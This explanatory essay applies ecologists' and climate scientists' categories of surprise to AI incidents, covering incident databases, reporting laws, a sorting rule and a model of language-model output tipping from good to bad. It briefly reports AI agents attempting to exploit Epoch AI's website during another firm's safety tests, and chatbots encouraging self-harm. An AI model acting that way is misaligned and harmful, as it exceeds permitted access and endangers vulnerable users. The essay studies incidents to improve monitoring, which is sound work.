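# Classifying kinds of surprise in AI deployment with categories from ecology and climate science

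## What ecologists and climate scientists mean by surprise

In ecology and climate science, a surprise is an event or finding that differs in kind from what informed people expected of a natural system. For example, a fish stock may collapse under a quota that its managers thought safe, or a lake that was clear for generations may turn green in one summer and stay green. Since the 1980s, researchers in both fields have tried to explain how such events arise, and several have sorted them into types. Sorting is useful because some types may give more warning than others. Argonne National Laboratory's *Exploring the concept of climate surprises* (1998), a review that covered psychology, military affairs, health care and humour, concluded that some surprises are unpredictable, but that people could anticipate several other types and prevent the damage.

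Operators of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a similar difficulty. Many AI incidents, meaning documented events in which an AI system in use caused or nearly caused harm, surprised the people who had built or bought the system. Nobody appears to have published a study that applies the ecologists' types of surprise to such incidents, so the classification attempted below is new. Some of the types may fit AI incidents poorly.

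The phrase "climate surprise" is something of an accident. Hans Oeschger, a Swiss climate physicist, was among the first to warn that rising carbon dioxide might push the circulation that shapes the climate from one mode into another. His colleague Herman Zimmerman recalls in a National Academies publication that the two were editing some of Oeschger's work in Bern in the 1990s when Oeschger could not find quite the right English expression, and they left "climate surprise" in.

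### Holling's definition

Most later writers start from the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling, who defined surprise in a chapter on the resilience of land ecosystems in Clark and Munn's *Sustainable Development of the Biosphere* (1986). *Ecological surprise* (2017), a review by Filbee-Dexter, Pittman and colleagues, quotes his definition. In it, Holling says that surprises occur when causes turn out to be sharply different from what people had thought, when behaviour is profoundly unexpected, and when an action produces the opposite of the intended result. In short, they occur "when perceived reality departs qualitatively from expectation".

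Each clause covers a different sort of mistake. The standard example of the first, being wrong about causes, comes from the work of the American ecologist Robert Paine. In the 1960s most ecologists pictured an ecosystem as many components of about equal importance. Paine showed in 1966 that a single species could shape a whole community far out of proportion to its size or numbers. The accepted account of what held the ecosystem together was wrong, although the ecosystem's behaviour had not changed. An insect outbreak that kills old-growth forest over a wide area fits the second clause, because nobody expected the behaviour itself. The third covers the fishery, where managers set a quota to keep the catch sustainable and the stock collapses.

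Holling joined the three clauses with "and", so taken literally, an event would have to meet all three, and very few would. Later ecologists read them as alternatives. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues list much the same three but join them with "or": people fail to anticipate a change, fail to influence an ecosystem as they intended, or discover something that contradicts accepted knowledge.

The word "qualitatively" also matters, because it excludes ordinary forecasting errors. A biologist who forecasts a catch of thirty tonnes and sees twenty-seven landed has made such an error, but one who makes the same forecast and finds no fish has misunderstood the system. Lance Gunderson, an ecologist at Emory University who worked with Holling, kept this requirement and defined surprise as a qualitative disagreement between an ecosystem's behaviour and prior expectations. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues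 require only a "significant deviation", and they measure the size of a surprise as the distance on a graph between a line showing what people expected and a line showing what happened. Their definition is easier to apply to data, but it includes any forecasting error that is large enough. The stricter definition is better for studying incidents, because the interesting cases are those in which people misunderstood the system and didn't just get a number wrong. From here on, surprise means a qualitative gap between what identifiable people expected of a system and what it did.

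Other definitions are narrower or wider. In 1995 the management scholar Andrew King reserved the term "ecological surprise" for unexpected and irreversible changes that humans cause in nature, which would exclude any damage to a lake that people later reversed. *Surprise*, a page of Portland State University course notes, reproduces a passage in which the economist Neil Kay used a wider definition. He counted events that nobody anticipated and also events that people had thought so improbable that they in effect discounted them. Including the second kind is sensible, because someone has mentioned the possibility of most disasters beforehand, and a definition that excluded those disasters would leave almost nothing to study.

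Researchers have already applied Holling's definition of surprise well beyond ecosystems. *Managing Surprises in Complex Systems* (2009) opens with surprises from the news, including the fall of the US housing and mortgage markets, hurricanes and the collapse of renewable resource stocks, and then introduces his definition. However, a definition can be easier to apply in another field than an explanation of mechanism.

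### Why surprise belongs to observers as well as systems

Holling argued in the same chapter that surprise depends on people as well as on the natural system, because it involves their attempts to understand the system, predict it and act on it to achieve something. The sociologist Matthias Gross added that people are surprised only once they notice that events have contradicted their beliefs.

Whether an event is a surprise therefore depends on whose expectations are in question. On March 28, 1979, the core of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. According to the National Academies' *Managing Technological Hazards*, the accident fell within the range of uncertainty that some risk assessors had put forward, yet it surprised the public and most scientists.

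In 2021, weather models had forecast a warmer summer than usual for the US Pacific Northwest. Many places in the region then broke their all-time temperature records by more than 5 °C, and the heat surprised even climate scientists, as Sidder (2024) reports in *Expecting the unexpected could help us prepare for climate extremes*. The forecast was right about the direction but gave no reason to expect temperatures so far outside the historical record, so it would have been of little help to a hospital deciding how many beds to clear.

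Randomness alone does not produce surprise. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues point out that many ecologists regard unpredictable events as an unremarkable part of nature. A new species found on a deep-sea research cruise is a discovery but hardly a surprising one, because biologists expect such cruises to find new species. At the other extreme, an observer who can predict a system perfectly is never surprised by it.

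The Argonne review attributes these expectations to prior experience, belief systems and level of education. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues add social networks, mental shortcuts and simplified mental models. They also describe a tendency to explain an event by what happened just before it, although delays in natural systems can put years between a cause and its effect. As a result, the people watching a system often hold expectations that fit its recent past very well.

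Events can also stop being surprising as people learn about them. Ecologists now know that a heavily fertilised lake can suddenly fill with algae and lose its oxygen, and Filbee-Dexter and colleagues write that this should no longer surprise anyone. The lakes have not changed, but an event that counted as a surprise in 1970 might now be attributed to negligence.

Some ecologists limit whose expectations count. In *Understanding and predicting ecological dynamics* (2008), Daniel Doak and colleagues describe a surprise as an outcome that strongly contradicts the clear, well-informed expectations of an experienced biologist. This excludes plain ignorance, such as a visitor's astonishment at a forest fire, but it also excludes the expectations of fishers, farmers and officials, which often decide what happens to an ecosystem. Gunderson's definition, which he confined to managed systems, includes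 managers' expectations.

### A lake that turns from clear to turbid

Ecologists explain many surprises with a small set of terms, which the example of a shallow lake among farms can illustrate. The water is clear, partly because rooted plants cover the bottom, where they hold the mud in place and shelter the tiny animals that graze on algae. Every year rain washes phosphorus, a plant nutrient, off the fields into the lake, and some of it settles in the mud. For decades swimmers and anglers notice no difference. Then one summer a storm washes in an unusually large load. Algae cloud the water, the plants on the bottom lose their light and die, and waves stir up the bare mud. The water is still cloudy the following year, even without another big storm.

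The algae are the fast variable, the quantity that people watch day to day. The phosphorus stored in the mud is a slow variable, which changes gradually and sets how much disturbance the lake can take. As the phosphorus rises, it can reach a threshold, the value beyond which the system moves to a different state. The move from lasting clarity to lasting turbidity is a regime shift, and it lasts because each state maintains itself. Plants keep the water clear, but once it becomes turbid, shade and loose mud keep them from coming back.

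Ecologists define resilience as the amount of disturbance a system can absorb without changing state. Engineers often use the word for the speed at which a system returns to normal after a disturbance. *Incomplete Knowledge, Uncertainty, and Surprise* (2021), a chapter on planning in cities, explains the ecological sense with a common image, a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys. The ball is the system's present condition, and each valley is a state in which the system tends to stay. A disturbance such as a storm pushes the ball up the side of its valley, and normally it rolls back. As the slow variable changes, the valley becomes smaller. The ball may still sit at the bottom, so an observer who looks only at the ball sees nothing wrong, but a push it would once have rolled back from now carries it over the ridge.

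The storm is a proximate cause, one that acts just before the event, while the long accumulation of phosphorus is an underlying driver. People tend to blame the storm, and they are right in the sense that the lake might have stayed clear for another year without it. But the same storm thirty years earlier would have had no lasting effect. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues describe such proximate causes as often only the last in a long series of impacts.

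Undoing the damage is harder than doing it. If the farmers cut their runoff back to the level of the year before the collapse, the lake may well stay turbid. They may have to cut it far below that level before the plants return. Ecologists call this hysteresis: the need to push a condition back well past the point of collapse before the system recovers. (The lake also has an equation, which belongs with the fuller treatment of slow changes.)

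The threshold between a system's stable states can move, and the depth of the valley can change with it, according to *Incomplete Knowledge, Uncertainty, and Surprise*. Planners sometimes assume that the threshold is fixed, even when they accept that the system has more than one stable state. A lake manager who has measured the dangerous level of phosphorus once cannot assume that it will stay the same. The same chapter cites evidence of alternative states in coral reefs, oceans, forests and arid lands, although it also describes regime shifts as difficult to predict.

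In climate science, a National Academies report on abrupt change makes a related distinction between abrupt changes in the climate and abrupt impacts of gradual climate change. For example, a road on frozen ground can fail in one season after decades of slow warming, even if the temperature record shows no jump. Someone who watched only the road couldn't tell whether the climate had changed abruptly or gradually.

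The last term is scale, the level of space, time or organisation at which a process runs. Algae multiply within days in a single bay, while phosphorus builds up over decades across the whole lake. The price of grain, which affects how much fertiliser farmers spread, depends on markets far larger than the lake's surroundings. Holling came to see ecosystems as nested cycles of change, with small, quick cycles inside large, slow ones. His essay *From Complex Regions to Complex Worlds*, republished by Synthetic Zero in 2025, describes hierarchies of these cycles that start at the size of centimetres. When a process at one level changes how a process at another level works, ecologists call this a cross-scale interaction. An example would be a rise in world grain prices that leads farmers to spread more fertiliser, which then feeds algae in the lake.

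### Four ways of sorting surprises

Harvey Brooks, an American physicist who turned to science policy, wrote a chapter on types of surprise for the same 1986 volume as Holling. It dealt more with technology and institutions than with nature. Brooks distinguished unexpected discrete events, discontinuities in long-term trends, and sudden public awareness of new information. Three Mile Island fits the first type. The loss of Arctic sea ice, which has been faster than models predicted, comes close to the second. The third can occur without any new change in the system. For example, when British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, the loss had already been growing for several years.

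Robert Kates, a geographer, and William Clark, one of the editors of the 1986 volume, proposed four types of surprise in 1996. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues summarise them as rare events with serious consequences, common events that escape detection or prevention, unexpected consequences of human action, and consequences that people expected but attributed to the wrong action. The Pacific Northwest heat wave would fit the first type. Legionnaires' disease fits the second, because after the 1976 outbreak investigators traced earlier outbreaks to the same bacterium, which doctors had seen but not recognised. In a lecture for the SDG Academy, a teaching platform on sustainable development, Peterson illustrates the third with mosquitoes that became resistant to the insecticide DDT. Spraying killed the vulnerable insects and left the resistant ones to breed. To illustrate the fourth, suppose townspeople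 expect a new sewage works to spoil their lake. The lake does turn green, but because of phosphorus from farms.

Gunderson distinguished local surprise, cross-scale surprise and true novelty in *Adaptive dancing* (2002), a chapter on crises in managed ecosystems that ecologists usually cite as 2003. Judging by the labels, a local surprise is unexpected to people in one place, whatever people elsewhere may know, a cross-scale surprise begins at one level and appears at another, and a true novelty is outside anyone's experience. A village has a local surprise when its lake turns green long after lakes in the next county did. Peterson's lecture describes regime shifts that arise as global forces change how local places are connected, which could serve as examples of cross-scale surprise. AIDS, which the National Academies chapter lists among the major surprises of its time, is a fair candidate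 for true novelty, though only a partial one, because doctors had seen many epidemics but none that destroyed the immune system.

Doak and colleagues drew their types from field ecology. Dynamic surprises are unexpected changes in how many organisms, or which species, live in a community, such as the insect outbreak in the old-growth forest. Pattern-based surprises are departures from an expected arrangement in space or time. The return of wolves to eastern Germany after more than a century's absence could count as one, if wolves were expected to remain absent. Intervention-based surprises follow from management or some other human disturbance. For example, managers have closed areas of sea to fishing, expecting the coral reefs there to recover, and seen no change.

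Doak's group also asked how common surprises are. They surveyed well-established field ecologists, and most of those who answered had met at least one major surprise in their careers, defined as a large, unanticipated change in a species' abundance caused by a process nobody had suspected. The survey is good evidence that surprises are a normal part of a working life in ecology, but it cannot be used to estimate their rate, because it does not give the share of studies or years in which one occurred. Established scientists have also had more time than beginners to encounter a surprise, and people remember surprising experiments better than ordinary ones. Doak and colleagues still concluded from the survey that better statistics alone would not remove this sort of uncertainty, and that managers should act with caution and adjust as they learn.

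The four lists are compatible, as the table shows by applying all of them to the lake example. The table also includes a distinction by the climate scientist Stephen Schneider and colleagues (1998) between strict surprises, which nobody foresaw, and imaginable surprises, which some people foresaw.

| Typology | Kinds of surprise | What separates the kinds | Where the turbid lake belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
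| Brooks (1986) | Discrete event; discontinuity in a trend; sudden awareness of new information | Shape of the change; for the last kind, what people knew | Discontinuity in a trend |
| Kates and Clark (1996) | Rare and serious event; common event that escapes detection; unexpected consequence of human action; expected consequence with the wrong cause assigned | Frequency and cause; for the second and fourth kinds, also what people noticed or believed | Unexpected consequence of human action |
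| Gunderson (2002) | Local surprise; cross-scale surprise; true novelty | Levels involved; for the last kind, what people knew | Local if other lakes turned earlier; cross-scale if grain prices drove the runoff |
| Doak and colleagues (2008) | Dynamic; pattern-based; intervention-based | What changed; for the last kind, the cause | Dynamic |
| Schneider and colleagues (1998) | Strict; imaginable | What people knew | Imaginable, since ecologists now understand the process |

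These lists are compatible because they cover different aspects of surprise. A single event can be a discontinuity, have a human origin, involve several scales and be imaginable to specialists.

Apart from Schneider's pair, every list in the table changes its sorting principle partway through. Brooks sorts some surprises by shape and others by public awareness. Doak's first two kinds describe what an ecologist sees and the third describes how it came about, so a fish stock that collapses under a new quota is both dynamic and intervention-based. This matters little to an ecologist who wants to remember the variety of things that can go wrong, but it is more of a problem for anyone who wants to count cases. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues chose not to sort surprises at all, and their reasons bear on how well any such categories fit.

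### The five kinds

The most useful question about an AI incident is how it arose, because the mechanism suggests what to monitor. Classifying by mechanism excludes several of the ecologists' types. Brooks's sudden public awareness, Kates and Clark's undetected events and misassigned causes, and Gunderson's local surprise all concern what people noticed or believed, and people can overlook or misunderstand an event of any origin. Doak's pattern-based type describes a kind of observation without specifying its cause.

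Five mechanisms remain. No ecologist or climate scientist proposed them as a set.

1. A sudden break is an abrupt change in the level or the trend of a measured behaviour. It comes from Brooks, whose second type is a discontinuity in a long-term trend, with those of his discrete events that show up as a jump in something people measure.
2. A slow change that reaches a threshold comes from the ecology of resilience and regime shifts that Holling began in 1973. None of the four typologies gives it a place of its own, although it is the mechanism ecologists have worked out in most detail.
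3. A cross-scale interaction, in which a process at one level changes how a process at another level works, comes from Gunderson.
4. An intervention surprise is an unexpected result of a deliberate change to the system. It has the widest support: Holling's third clause, Kates and Clark's third type and Doak's intervention-based type all describe it.
5. An event without precedent comes from Gunderson's true novelty and from Schneider's strict surprise. It is the odd one out, since it still depends on what people knew, and it stays on the list because monitoring designed around past events is least likely to catch it.

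The kinds can overlap. A sudden break may be the visible end of a slow change, as in the lake. Someone with records of the algae but not the phosphorus cannot tell whether a slow change led to the break.

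## How an AI incident is sorted by kind of surprise

Sorting an AI incident by how it arose requires knowing what people expected of the system, what it did, and what had changed beforehand. Public records usually describe what the system did but contain much less about the other two.

### Where the records come from

A US non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections of AI incidents. Contributors submit news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors decide which of them describe an incident. An alleged harm or near miss to people, property or the environment counts if it implicates an AI system. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents there in spring 2026. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so what a fairly small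 group reads affects what the database contains.

In *AI Incident Roundup*, the editor Atherton (2026) reported 108 new incidents from November 2025 to January 2026. Atherton reported 148 for May to July, and by mid-November the newest incident was number 1828. These figures partly reflect where editors looked. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton worked backwards through the local news and added older cases that foreign media had ignored. The resulting cluster doesn't mean that Kosovo had an unusual number of incidents.

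The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses software to compile a larger collection. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then label the event as an incident, a hazard or neither. An incident must have led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to such harm. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026, and on December 3, 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,565 of the two combined. One of the newest hazards was a warning by Elon Musk that AI could lead to human extinction. Hazards are of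 little use for classifying surprises because they can be forecasts like this one, where nothing has yet happened that could surprise anyone.

Even the monitor's incident data need cleaning. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. One reason is that the monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event, so it can record coverage of a later lawsuit as a new incident.

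The third source is the post-mortem, an account of a failure by the organisation that built or ran the system. In principle it is the best of the three, because outsiders rarely have the system's logs or know what its developers had tested. However, developers choose what to publish. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. A company may still describe a failure on its own website. Victims sometimes write accounts too. The research group Epoch AI published one in November 2026, after AI agents had tried to exploit its website during another firm's safety tests. Epoch did not name any models, because it had not verified which ones were involved.

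*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares the main public collections of AI incidents and finds that none requires editors to record the mechanism behind an AI agent's failure, although the AI Incident Database has optional fields for causes. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards (2025) accepts that the database has fallen short of its original aim of technical learning, modelled on aviation, and argues that the 962 incidents it then held were more informative about how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to failures.

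### Why slow harm is missing

An incident has to pass six filters before it enters a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition.

Because the losses multiply, a moderate bias at each filter can produce a severe one overall. Suppose, using invented percentages, that each filter lets through 80% of sudden incidents and 50% of slow ones. About 26 of every 100 sudden incidents would then reach the database, but fewer than 2 of every 100 slow ones. If the two kinds were equally common, the database would contain about seventeen sudden incidents for every slow one.

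Mengesha and colleagues contrast a chatbot whose shocking answer spreads online with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. The chatbot's answer is very likely to be recorded in an incident database. The credit model may do more damage, but no single applicant can see the pattern, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about emotional dependence on chatbots, which builds up without producing an event to report. The AIAAIC repository, a hand-curated list of AI incidents and controversies, excludes gradual harm by definition. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), it defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public".

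The self-harm cases give some idea of how much the AI Incident Database misses. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use to estimate that US users had about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and about 4 million in 2025. Total conversations about self-harm tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share in which the chatbot responded this way fell from roughly 60% to a third. The estimate extends one company's figures to the whole industry and could be well off, but the database entries alone could not have shown that the number of such responses was rising while the rate fell.

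Press attention also shifts over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted coverage into 14 themes and found that some themes took a growing share, others took a shrinking share, and others came and went. For these reasons, a count of incidents by kind of surprise cannot show how common each kind is. A low count of slow changes would be weak evidence that slow changes are rare.

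### Cases that editors find hard to record

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the database's editors describe the cases that give them the most trouble, beginning with incidents that have no clear start or end (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many of the families' children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. It is unclear when the problematic parts of the algorithm came into use, so one can't tell whether the harm followed a deliberate change or grew out of an older practice.

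Repetition is also a problem, because a translation system can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of people and the editors do not want thousands of entries. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed filing such repeats as "variants" under the first incident with similar causes. Under this scheme, an entry may represent one event or thousands.

Some harm appears only in aggregate. One entry covers a report that YouTube recommended more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the election. The editors consider the danger to society considerable, but it is hard to name an individual who was injured. Paeth and colleagues add that some facts are unavailable even to developers, who may not have kept the logs. A sorting rule therefore has to accept "unknown" as an answer.

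### What reporting laws will add

New laws will produce reports that don't depend on journalists, though mostly about severe events. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office. The Act's original timetable set August 2025 as the start date for the duties on general-purpose models and August 2026 for most of the others, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone much of the high-risk regime. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the public does not receive these reports.

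According to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives large developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives them 72 hours, and the article adds that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Mengesha and colleagues describe the California and New York laws as very narrow because they apply to a handful of developers, concern catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and do not require anyone to publish the reports.

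A harm that builds up slowly across many people would probably not trigger any of these reporting duties. The laws could help more with identifying causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which developers would report the chain of events behind a serious incident, along with "a root cause analysis". Public databases lack this information, but outside researchers will benefit from the reports only if regulators share them.

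### The five questions

The following rule turns the five kinds of surprise into questions about an incident. It is new, and nobody has tested whether two people using it would reach the same answers.

1. Whose expectation failed, and where did they write it down? Release notes, test results, contracts and safety plans are all good evidence. Without a written expectation, an incident may still be harmful, but calling it a surprise is partly guesswork.
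2. Did a deliberate change come first? If an update, a new rule or a safeguard contributed to the outcome, the incident is an intervention surprise. Timing alone proves little, because companies change AI systems so often that almost any incident follows some change.
3. Had a background condition been drifting? If so, the incident may be a slow change that reached a threshold. The evidence should be a series of measurements, or at least several dated observations.
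4. Did the outcome need two levels to interact? It is a cross-scale interaction if events at one level, such as a single user's conversation, could not have caused the harm without a process at another, such as a market.
5. Had anyone described it beforehand? If nobody had, it is an event without precedent. If somebody had, it was an imaginable surprise, and the other answers decide its label.

The category "sudden break" has no sorting question of its own, because the term describes the shape of a change, not its cause. It is the main label for an incident when a measured behaviour jumps and the record doesn't show why.

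Each incident gets one main label and any number of contributing ones. An event that nobody had described before gets "without precedent" as its main label, even if its mechanism later becomes clear, because nobody would have known to monitor for it. Otherwise, the main label names the factor without which the incident would not have happened. Often there are two such factors, like the storm and the stored phosphorus in the lake, and then the main label names the one people could have measured earlier. This tie-break favours slow changes, so anyone counting main labels should count the contributing ones too.

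Written expectations can be found in company filings. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must describe their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents for which they had the company's filings from before and after. In 45% of them, the company had already disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

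These filings can show that someone at the company had thought of a type of harm, but not what the engineers expected. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and a lawyer who lists "errors" as a risk has not predicted any particular error. A company may also foresee a harm to other people but leave it out of the filing because it considers the harm unimportant to investors.

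### Warnings that people forget

A warning may not change what anyone expects. In *Surprise ecologies*, the anthropologist de Vries (2019) studied how certain floods came to surprise residents who lived beside water in four flood-prone US neighbourhoods, in California, Louisiana, North Carolina and Georgia. De Vries interviewed 75 people and searched local archives between 2000 and 2005, and groups the reasons for their surprise under ignorance, naivety and denial.

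Ignorance means that people had no past events to refer to. Savannah dates from 1733, but its engineers were using a flood database that went back only 20 years, and the city's archives had no flood data for 1928 to 1955. Naivety means that people once remembered such events, but the memory faded. In Felton Grove, California, homes changed hands faster than on drier land nearby, so fewer residents over time had seen a serious flood. The government made this worse by raising houses above flood level, because elderly residents, who remembered the most, left when they had to climb the new stairs.

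In denial, people know about the past or the risk but draw the wrong conclusion. After engineers built a dam upstream of Kinston, North Carolina, residents thought the river had been tamed. Memory can mislead in other ways too: many older people in New Orleans had survived Hurricane Betsy at home in 1965, and so they stayed at home for Hurricane Katrina in 2005. (De Vries counts this as naivety, but the memory itself was intact.)

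De Vries chose neighbourhoods where a flood had surprised people and did not compare them with places where residents had remembered and prepared. The study therefore shows how memory can fail, but not how often such failures cause surprises. When somebody had described an AI incident beforehand, investigators can use the study to ask whether the people in charge never received the warning, lost it, or misread it.

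### A worked example

Suppose a bus company's website has a chatbot, built by a small software firm, that answers questions about refunds using documents the bus company supplies. After the employee who deleted old documents leaves, the share of documents that are outdated grows from 2% to 15% over two years. Few passengers notice, because the chatbot passes a question to staff when documents conflict. Then the software firm installs an update that makes the chatbot answer more questions itself. Within a week, the chatbot has promised several hundred passengers refunds that the bus company does not owe.

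The developer predicted in its release notes that the update would produce more answers with no loss of accuracy, and its tests, which used tidy documents, supported this. The developer is surprised that the update made things worse. The bus company, as the operator, had a contract that required answers based on current rules. Its managers are surprised that old documents still matter, because they had published the new rules on time. Passengers expected the company to honour the answers they got on its website, and are surprised only when it refuses to pay.

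The incident followed a deliberate change and a gradual drift in a background condition. It did not require two levels to interact, since each false promise involved one passenger and one chatbot. The software firm's manual had also described the problem, warning that the chatbot might quote outdated documents. The employee who left had read that warning, but the replacement had not.

Staff would have caught most of the conflicts without the update, and there would have been little to get wrong if the documents had been current. The main label is a slow change, because the bus company could have counted outdated documents during the two years before the update. An intervention surprise is a contributing label. Only the bus company could have done that counting. The software firm's best chance to catch the problem was to test the update on the bus company's real documents before installing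 it.

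## Sudden breaks in behaviour or in a trend

Ecologists and climate scientists call a sudden break a discontinuity, but they use that word for at least three situations with different causes.

In an outside step, something outside the system moves the measured quantity to a new level, as when a dam opens and the river below it rises within the hour. In a trend break, the quantity starts to rise or fall at a different rate without jumping to a new level, as when a fish stock that has grown by 2% a year begins to shrink by 5% a year. In an internal jump, the system responds abruptly to a smooth change in conditions. The ice-core scientist Richard Alley compares this to leaning out of a canoe, where leaning a little tilts the canoe a little, but leaning slightly further tips everyone into the lake (recounted in Cox, 2005, *Climate Crash*).

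The best-known internal jumps come from Greenland, where layers of old snow preserve a record of past temperatures. The ice cores contain at least two dozen abrupt shifts in the last 110,000 years. Hans Oeschger, the physicist behind the phrase "climate surprise", realised that the pace of such a shift may have nothing to do with the pace of whatever forced it, and that the new state could last a thousand years or more. Cox adds that climate models could not reproduce many of these shifts even after scientists knew about them. As with the algae in the lake, the temperature record alone can't show which kind of break occurred, and researchers also need a record of the forcing. (Slow drift towards a threshold is one route to an internal jump, and the next section covers it.)

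### Language models that tip in the middle of a response

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, describe a possible internal jump in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In their account, a model can produce several good sentences and then switch to bad ones without anyone changing anything. They published their first formula for the switch in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025).

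A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Inside the model each token is a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The dot product of two arrows, written X·Y, is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is large when both arrows are long and point the same way. The formula describes a simplified attention head, the component that relates each token to the ones before it. Such a head chooses the next token in four steps:

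1. It takes the dot product of the newest token's arrow with the arrow of every token so far.
2. It turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each number and dividing by the total.
3. It averages all the arrows using these weights. The result is the context vector.
4. It picks the token whose arrow has the largest dot product with the context vector. (Developers can add randomness here, but the formula assumes they have not.)

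Let P stand for a token in the user's prompt, B for good output and D for bad output. If the prompt favours B, the model writes B, which moves the context vector towards B. Suppose D's vector points in nearly the same direction as B's but is longer, so that B·D is greater than B·B. Then D's score grows faster than B's as the context vector approaches B, and at some point D overtakes B, even though the model's output until then has been good.

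The overtaking point follows from setting the two scores equal. After N good outputs, each prompt token has a weight proportional to e^(P·B), and each good output has a weight proportional to e^(B·B). Solving for N gives

N = [ sum over the prompt of (P·B − P·D) × e^(P·B) ] ÷ [ (B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B) ]

rounded up to a whole number. The top line measures how strongly the prompt favours good output. The bottom line measures how far each new good output shifts the balance towards bad output.

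*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) gives a numerical example. The prompt is a single token with the vector (0.383, −0.321), B is (0.820, 0) and D is (0.866, 0.500). The numerator is about 0.196 and the denominator about 0.074, so the ratio is about 2.6, which rounds to 3. The model writes three good outputs and then turns to bad ones. Although the context vector moves smoothly throughout, the output changes suddenly because only the highest score counts in the fourth step.

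The arrows for the prompt and for B and D are all fixed before the response begins, so the tipping point is fixed too. Johnson and Huo argue that adding "please" and "thank you" makes almost no difference, because the arrows for polite words are nearly perpendicular to those for both good and bad content.

Real models have many attention heads in many layers, along with other components. Johnson and Huo (2026) tested the formula on such models in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. They fed six good phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and six bad ones, such as "The Earth is flat", through each model and averaged its internal vectors for each group to get B and D. Across six models with 124 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), the formula correctly classified bad answers as immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases, compared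 with 13 for always guessing "immediate".

The margin is small, since someone whose guesses are right 72% of the time would get at least 16 of 18 right about 9% of the time by luck. Most of the bad answers also came immediately, so the test contained few examples of a response that starts well and then turns bad, which is the case that would surprise a user.

A later test in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) added a model with 12 billion parameters and scored 19 out of 21. It used three loaded questions, on the shape of the Earth, the dangers of vaccines and whether hurting people is fun. Johnson and Huo also tracked the score of the bad answer (D) minus the score of the good answer (B) through the layers of the largest model. The difference was slightly negative at first, favouring the good answer, then turned positive and grew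 to 405 times its early size. For a control question about the capital of France, it grew only 25-fold. The layers therefore built up the preference for the bad answer, which was not present in the word vectors that entered the model.

Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had been harmed by their conversations with chatbots. The share of earlier content that was bad predicted the next reply far better than the length of the conversation did. This agrees with the formula, but it could also happen if some conversations were about more dangerous subjects than others. Johnson and Huo argue that their results exclude this explanation.

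The theory has other limits. The clean switch occurs when the model runs with little randomness, but chatbots normally run with some. As the researchers increased the randomness, output from the 12-billion-parameter model went from frozen to intermittent to noisy. In the example from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the output switches from one endlessly repeated phrase to another, a fault that current chatbots seldom show. The method also fails on negation, because "The Earth is not flat" has nearly the same vectors as "The Earth is flat". In their newest paper, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) extend the theory to many layers, acknowledge the "massive over-simplifications" of the single-head version, and add that the mechanism does not cover every failure.

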